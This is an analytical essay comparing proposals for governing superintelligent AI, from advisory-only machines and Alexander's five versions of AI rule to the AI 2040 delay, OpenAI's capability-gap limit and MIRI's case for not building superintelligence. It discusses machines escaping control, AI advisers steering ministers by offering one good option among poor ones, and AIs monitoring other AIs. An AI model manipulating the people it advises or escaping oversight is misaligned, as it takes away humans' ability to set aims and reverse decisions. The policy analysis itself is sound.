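People have proposed many ways to use very capable machines without reaching the point where hardly anyone can check them. The proposals range from machines that only give advice to a single machine that runs everything. They differ mainly in who sets the aims, who can reverse a decision, and whether the arrangement would survive rivalry between states or firms. Rivalry causes the most trouble, because a country could write an excellent constitution for its machines and then abandon it when a neighbour without one grew faster.

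### Machines that only advise

If machines only advise, elected politicians set the aims and can reverse any decision in the usual way. Bentham's Bulldog objects that people would ignore good advice. A legislature could make advice harder to ignore by requiring ministers to publish it and give reasons for rejecting it. British ministers already have to explain why if they set a carbon budget that differs from their official climate advisers' recommendation.

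A machine adviser can still steer the people it advises. A minister who asks it for three ways to fund hospitals might get one good plan and two bad ones, and so choose the plan the machine preferred. Consulting machines from several companies would help, but less than it might seem, because they make many of the same mistakes.

This arrangement is weakest where speed matters. Suppose two countries have rival drone fleets, and only one requires an officer to approve each shot. If the officer takes twenty seconds and the enemy's drones take less than one, that country will drop the rule by the end of the first battle. Mills reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. But a parliament can debate the pension age for three weeks without causing its country to lose a war.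 People could write rules in advance for the few decisions that can't wait, such as when to shoot down a missile, and keep making the rest themselves.

### Alexander's five versions of AI rule

In *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander names five versions of AI rule: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Someone could reasonably want one of these and fear another.

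A machine could leave politics to people until they threatened the constitution. Turkey's army saw itself in a similar role, as the guardian of the secular state of Kemal Atatürk, who founded the republic in 1923. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 before returning power to civilians.

A President Claude, named after Anthropic's model, would hold an office that normally comes with a legislature, courts and a fixed term. A parliament of angels would presumably consist of many benevolent machines that debate one another. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud, so a machine in that role might prevent wars but not run school lunch programs.

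The last version has no such limits. Teslo quotes Alexander's suggestion that people could just prompt a fully aligned AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

The offices that Alexander borrows for these names suggest some rough answers:

| Version | Who sets the aims? | Who can reverse a decision? | Would it last under rivalry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Elected governments, within a constitution | Elected governments, until the machine steps in | Only while politicians can't disarm the machine |
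| President Claude | Voters and legislators, in part | Voters, legislators and courts | Perhaps, unless rivals gain by dropping elections |
| Parliament of Angels | Whoever chooses the members | Whoever can dismiss the members | Doubtful, if debate makes it slow |
| Night Watchman | People, except on security | Nobody, on security | Probably, because it could stop the rivals |
| God | The machine | Nobody | Probably, if there is only one |

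A Kemalist machine would need to judge for itself when the constitution was in danger, because politicians about to abolish elections would tell it that nothing was wrong. But a guardian can judge very badly. Turkey's army justified its 1960 coup as a defence of democracy, and the military regime then hanged the prime minister it had deposed.

A President Claude would be easier to remove, but the company that made it could retrain it during its term, leaving voters with a different president from the one they elected. The law could forbid changes until the next election, but nobody could then fix faults discovered during the term.

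James Madison, who helped draft the American constitution, wrote in 1788 that human governments need controls because the people who run them are not angels. A parliament of machines would need controls too, unless people could be sure that its members were perfectly virtuous.

The night watchman might need almost as much power as God, though it looks like the most modest of the five. To prevent every war, it would have to be stronger than every army. It would also have to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, which might include the machine people wanted as its replacement. Its job could also grow without any change in its instructions. For example, if it decided that harming animals counted as violence, it would start closing farms.

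Alexander's God has the best chance of ending rivalry, but two countries could each build a god and give both the same prompt. If the two machines produced different plans for the world, people would have no say in how the machines resolved the difference.

### Waiting until 2040

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. Its newer scenario, *AI 2040*, describes what the group thinks people should do, which the group calls the least bad plan it knows of. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario as a wish list, not another prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down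 enough for the world to prepare.

The plan therefore prepares for a handover as well as postponing one, and Teslo considers it the most concrete account of handover available. During the delay, the two governments would set the aims, and either could reverse the policy by leaving the agreement. The approximately 6.5 billion people who live in neither country would depend on whatever influence their own governments had. After a handover, people could reverse decisions only if the terms allowed it and the machines complied.

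A ten-year agreement would give researchers time to develop better tests of whether machines deserve trust, but it would have to survive at least two American presidential elections, in 2032 and 2036. The history of arms control is mildly encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, and the treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States left it after giving six months' notice. An AI agreement would probably be harder to verify, because satellites can photograph missile sites, while an important advance in AI might be a few pages of code.

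A simple model shows how reliable the inspectors would have to be. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 10 to each government, secretly winning the race to superintelligence is worth 100, and a government caught cheating gets nothing. If inspectors catch a cheating government with probability *q*, cheating is worth 100(1 − *q*) on average. This is less than the value of keeping the agreement only if *q* is above 90%, which would be hard to achieve when inspectors are looking for code.

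Now suppose both governments believe that a hastily built superintelligence has an 80% chance of escaping their control, in which case it is worth nothing to them. Winning the race is then worth only 20 on average, and inspectors need to catch just over half of all cheats. If governments expected an escaped machine to kill them, they might not need inspectors. So evidence about the danger can reduce the need for inspection, but only if both governments believe it.

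### One star for people

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which people would keep the solar system and machines would direct everything beyond it. The Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, so people would give up nearly everything they might one day have.

People would set the aims within the solar system and could change them as often as they liked, but they could do neither outside it. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so if machines there began to mistreat digital minds, people would not find out for over four years, and any protest would take just as long to arrive.

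The boundary might not hold. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. Machines with the resources of a whole galaxy would have a much greater advantage over people than the United States had over the Sioux, and nobody could enforce a treaty against them. But they might have less reason to break it, because one more star would add almost nothing to what they already had.

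Rivalry among people would start earlier. If companies or countries expected machines to claim the galaxy, each would want to send its own machines first, with its own instructions. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, so no government now owns what the compromise would give away. People would have to agree on the machines' aims before the first launch, which would itself be an enormous collective decision.

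### The quarrel of November 2026

In late 2026, leaders of the companies that might build these machines argued publicly about handing control to them. On 18 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told The New York Times that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought giving control to AI would be a "terrible idea". He added that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people "should not be okay" with handing society over to AI.

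A week later, Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that it is better to do this safely than to fight to keep control. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also described an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that summed up Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

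Amodei replied the same day. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reports that he denied people should surrender their free will and distinguished between governing and automating tasks. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used. He said he had mixed views on automating whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought such automation would often save lives, but that companies might need to slow it down if jobs disappeared too quickly and limit how independently AI builds its successors. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that he compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he thought people should reject even if it were more efficient. Axios told Castro that it stood by its report.

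The distinction between tasks and government is useful, because when a machine designs a cancer drug, doctors can test the drug and regulators can reject it. But as the education ministry found, enough automated tasks can add up to control. Some tasks are also hard to separate from governing. Deciding who gets what, for example, is most of what a national budget does. Mills points out that in a 2024 essay Amodei described, only as a possibility, an economy in which AI systems make that decision according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. Amodei suggested that the systems' judgements could derive from human values.

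Williams doesn't believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing, and says that other leaders of Anthropic have been much more explicit. He also argues that this view is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, which has a lot of influence at Anthropic. But in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who opposes handover, checked the denial against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent with them. He adds that Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has disowned the "silent consensus" that machines will end up in charge.

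These accounts could all be true. Amodei may oppose machine government while some of his colleagues expect or want it. His denial is weak evidence about their views, and vice versa. Lovely objects instead that companies like Anthropic are building machines to replace people and that nobody voted for this. If he is right, it doesn't much matter whether Amodei is sincere.

Everyone in this argument had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic had gone public a week earlier, and its shares fell below their initial price on the day of Amodei's reply, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. The head of a newly listed company has good reason to deny wanting machines to rule, whatever he thinks. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic and gain if customers and politicians consider it the dangerous one. Axios had an interest in defending its scoop.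 Mills also found that some AI leaders privately worried that talk of handing over decisions was feeding a public backlash, which would give them a reason to condemn handover even if they had nothing against it.

Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as his. Mustafa Suleyman, a competitor who heads Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him about the slogans. The criticism was fair, but it also applies to Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that by September Claude was writing more than 90% of the company's code.

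### A limit on the gap

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made a more specific proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards worked before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

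They also accept that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned machine if it were far beyond their understanding. Rost made much the same point about a radical gap in ability. OpenAI proposes keeping the gap small enough that people can still set the aims and reverse decisions. If that worked, it would also largely answer Sparrow's objection to kind masters, because people could still overpower the machine.

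Any such limit needs a way to measure the gap. One possible measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 before seeing them, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

Perplexity is a precise measure of how well a model predicts text, but language models overtook people at that task years ago, when they were still very bad at most jobs. A rule based on perplexity would therefore have to specify how much better than people a model with a given score is at, for example, planning a war.

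The companies would also need to agree on the limit. A company in the lead would want it just above its latest model, while one that was behind would want time to catch up. If the companies set the limit themselves, the public would have no say in how far machines could surpass people. Governments could set it by law, but they would face the same problem of secret cheating as the parties to *AI 2040*.

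Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development on the same day. Amodei said that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Two weeks is not long, but a company can adopt such a rule without waiting for its rivals. A speed limit alone would still let machines leave people far behind eventually. If the only limit were on the gap, a company could reach it overnight, before anyone had checked that the safeguards worked.

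### Not building superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have long argued that nobody should build superintelligence with methods like today's. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence would very probably pursue its own goals, that these would very probably be the wrong ones, and that the expected result is human extinction. They think governments could still prevent this with a sufficiently aggressive response.

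If nobody built superintelligence, people would keep setting their own aims. The choice would also be easy to reverse, because a later generation with better methods could decide to build it. In the meantime, people would go without whatever a superintelligence would have contributed, including medicines that weaker machines couldn't find and that could have saved people with fatal diseases.

The difficulty is again how to make the decision last. Suppose that training a superintelligence takes 100,000 specialised chips, and that better methods halve this number every year. After ten years it would take about 100, which would fit in an ordinary office. Inspectors who could easily find a project using 100,000 chips might never find one using 100, so a lasting ban would probably have to cover some research as well as chips.

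A ban could also make cheating more rewarding. A secret project with 100,000 chips doesn't give a country much of an advantage while large companies are running millions, but it might let that country dominate the world if everyone else had dismantled their chips.

### Mowshowitz's challenge

Mowshowitz argues that every alternative to handover he knows of, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies have no better plan, know that people don't want a handover, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that somebody will work something out later.

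Competition is the main reason to take his challenge seriously. He quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as roon, who says that it is easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations do better the more they bet on AI, and so hand more of themselves over to it. For example, a firm whose managers approve every order may lose to one whose machine buys and sells all night.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, proposes that people use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. As long as the trustworthy systems stayed ahead, they could keep untrustworthy ones below the level at which they could endanger the world. This proposal is more specific than most talk of human control, but Barak accepts that people will lose control if things continue as they are. Mowshowitz replies that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know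 how to set or enforce.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the future will contain billions of AI systems and that no single machine, company or capital has to be in charge of them. Governing them would be a continuing process with no final handover. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the only choice is which machine will rule, but it is weaker against worries about gradual disempowerment, because people could lose their influence to billions of machines as easily as to one.

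Without an agreement, careful companies might try to win the race to build powerful AI. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause. But Alexander also wants to keep open a "plan C", in which the more responsible companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and then use their lead to make it safer before releasing it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is effectively the same plan that people who openly want to dominate have. Both groups believe that they are the good ones and must therefore build it first. If every company reasons this way, the race speeds up and the lead that was meant for making AI safer disappears.

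A better reply to Mowshowitz is that his exception has the same weakness as the plans he rejects. AI already exists, so an agreement not to build superintelligence is a limit on how capable machines may become. It would need inspectors, penalties and an agreed measure of capability, just as OpenAI's limit would. If governments could enforce the ban, they could probably enforce a slightly higher limit too. If they could enforce neither, a careful handover might not last any longer, because ruthless machines could outcompete the ones people had chosen.

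If no arrangement is certain to last, it matters what people would have left when one failed. Suppose a limit on AI holds for fifteen years and then collapses. People would still have governments, armies and officials who know how to run things, as well as fifteen more years of research into alignment. If a handover went wrong after fifteen years, they might have none of these. Mowshowitz could answer that a collapsing limit might give whoever cheated first control of the world, which could be worse than a handover that people had prepared for. How serious that danger is depends on how far ahead the cheat would be when others found out.

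Governments could at least require AI companies to report how much of their own research they have automated. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, wants them to do so. If one company's machines went from doing half of that research in January to nearly all of it in June, its government would know before the next model arrived.
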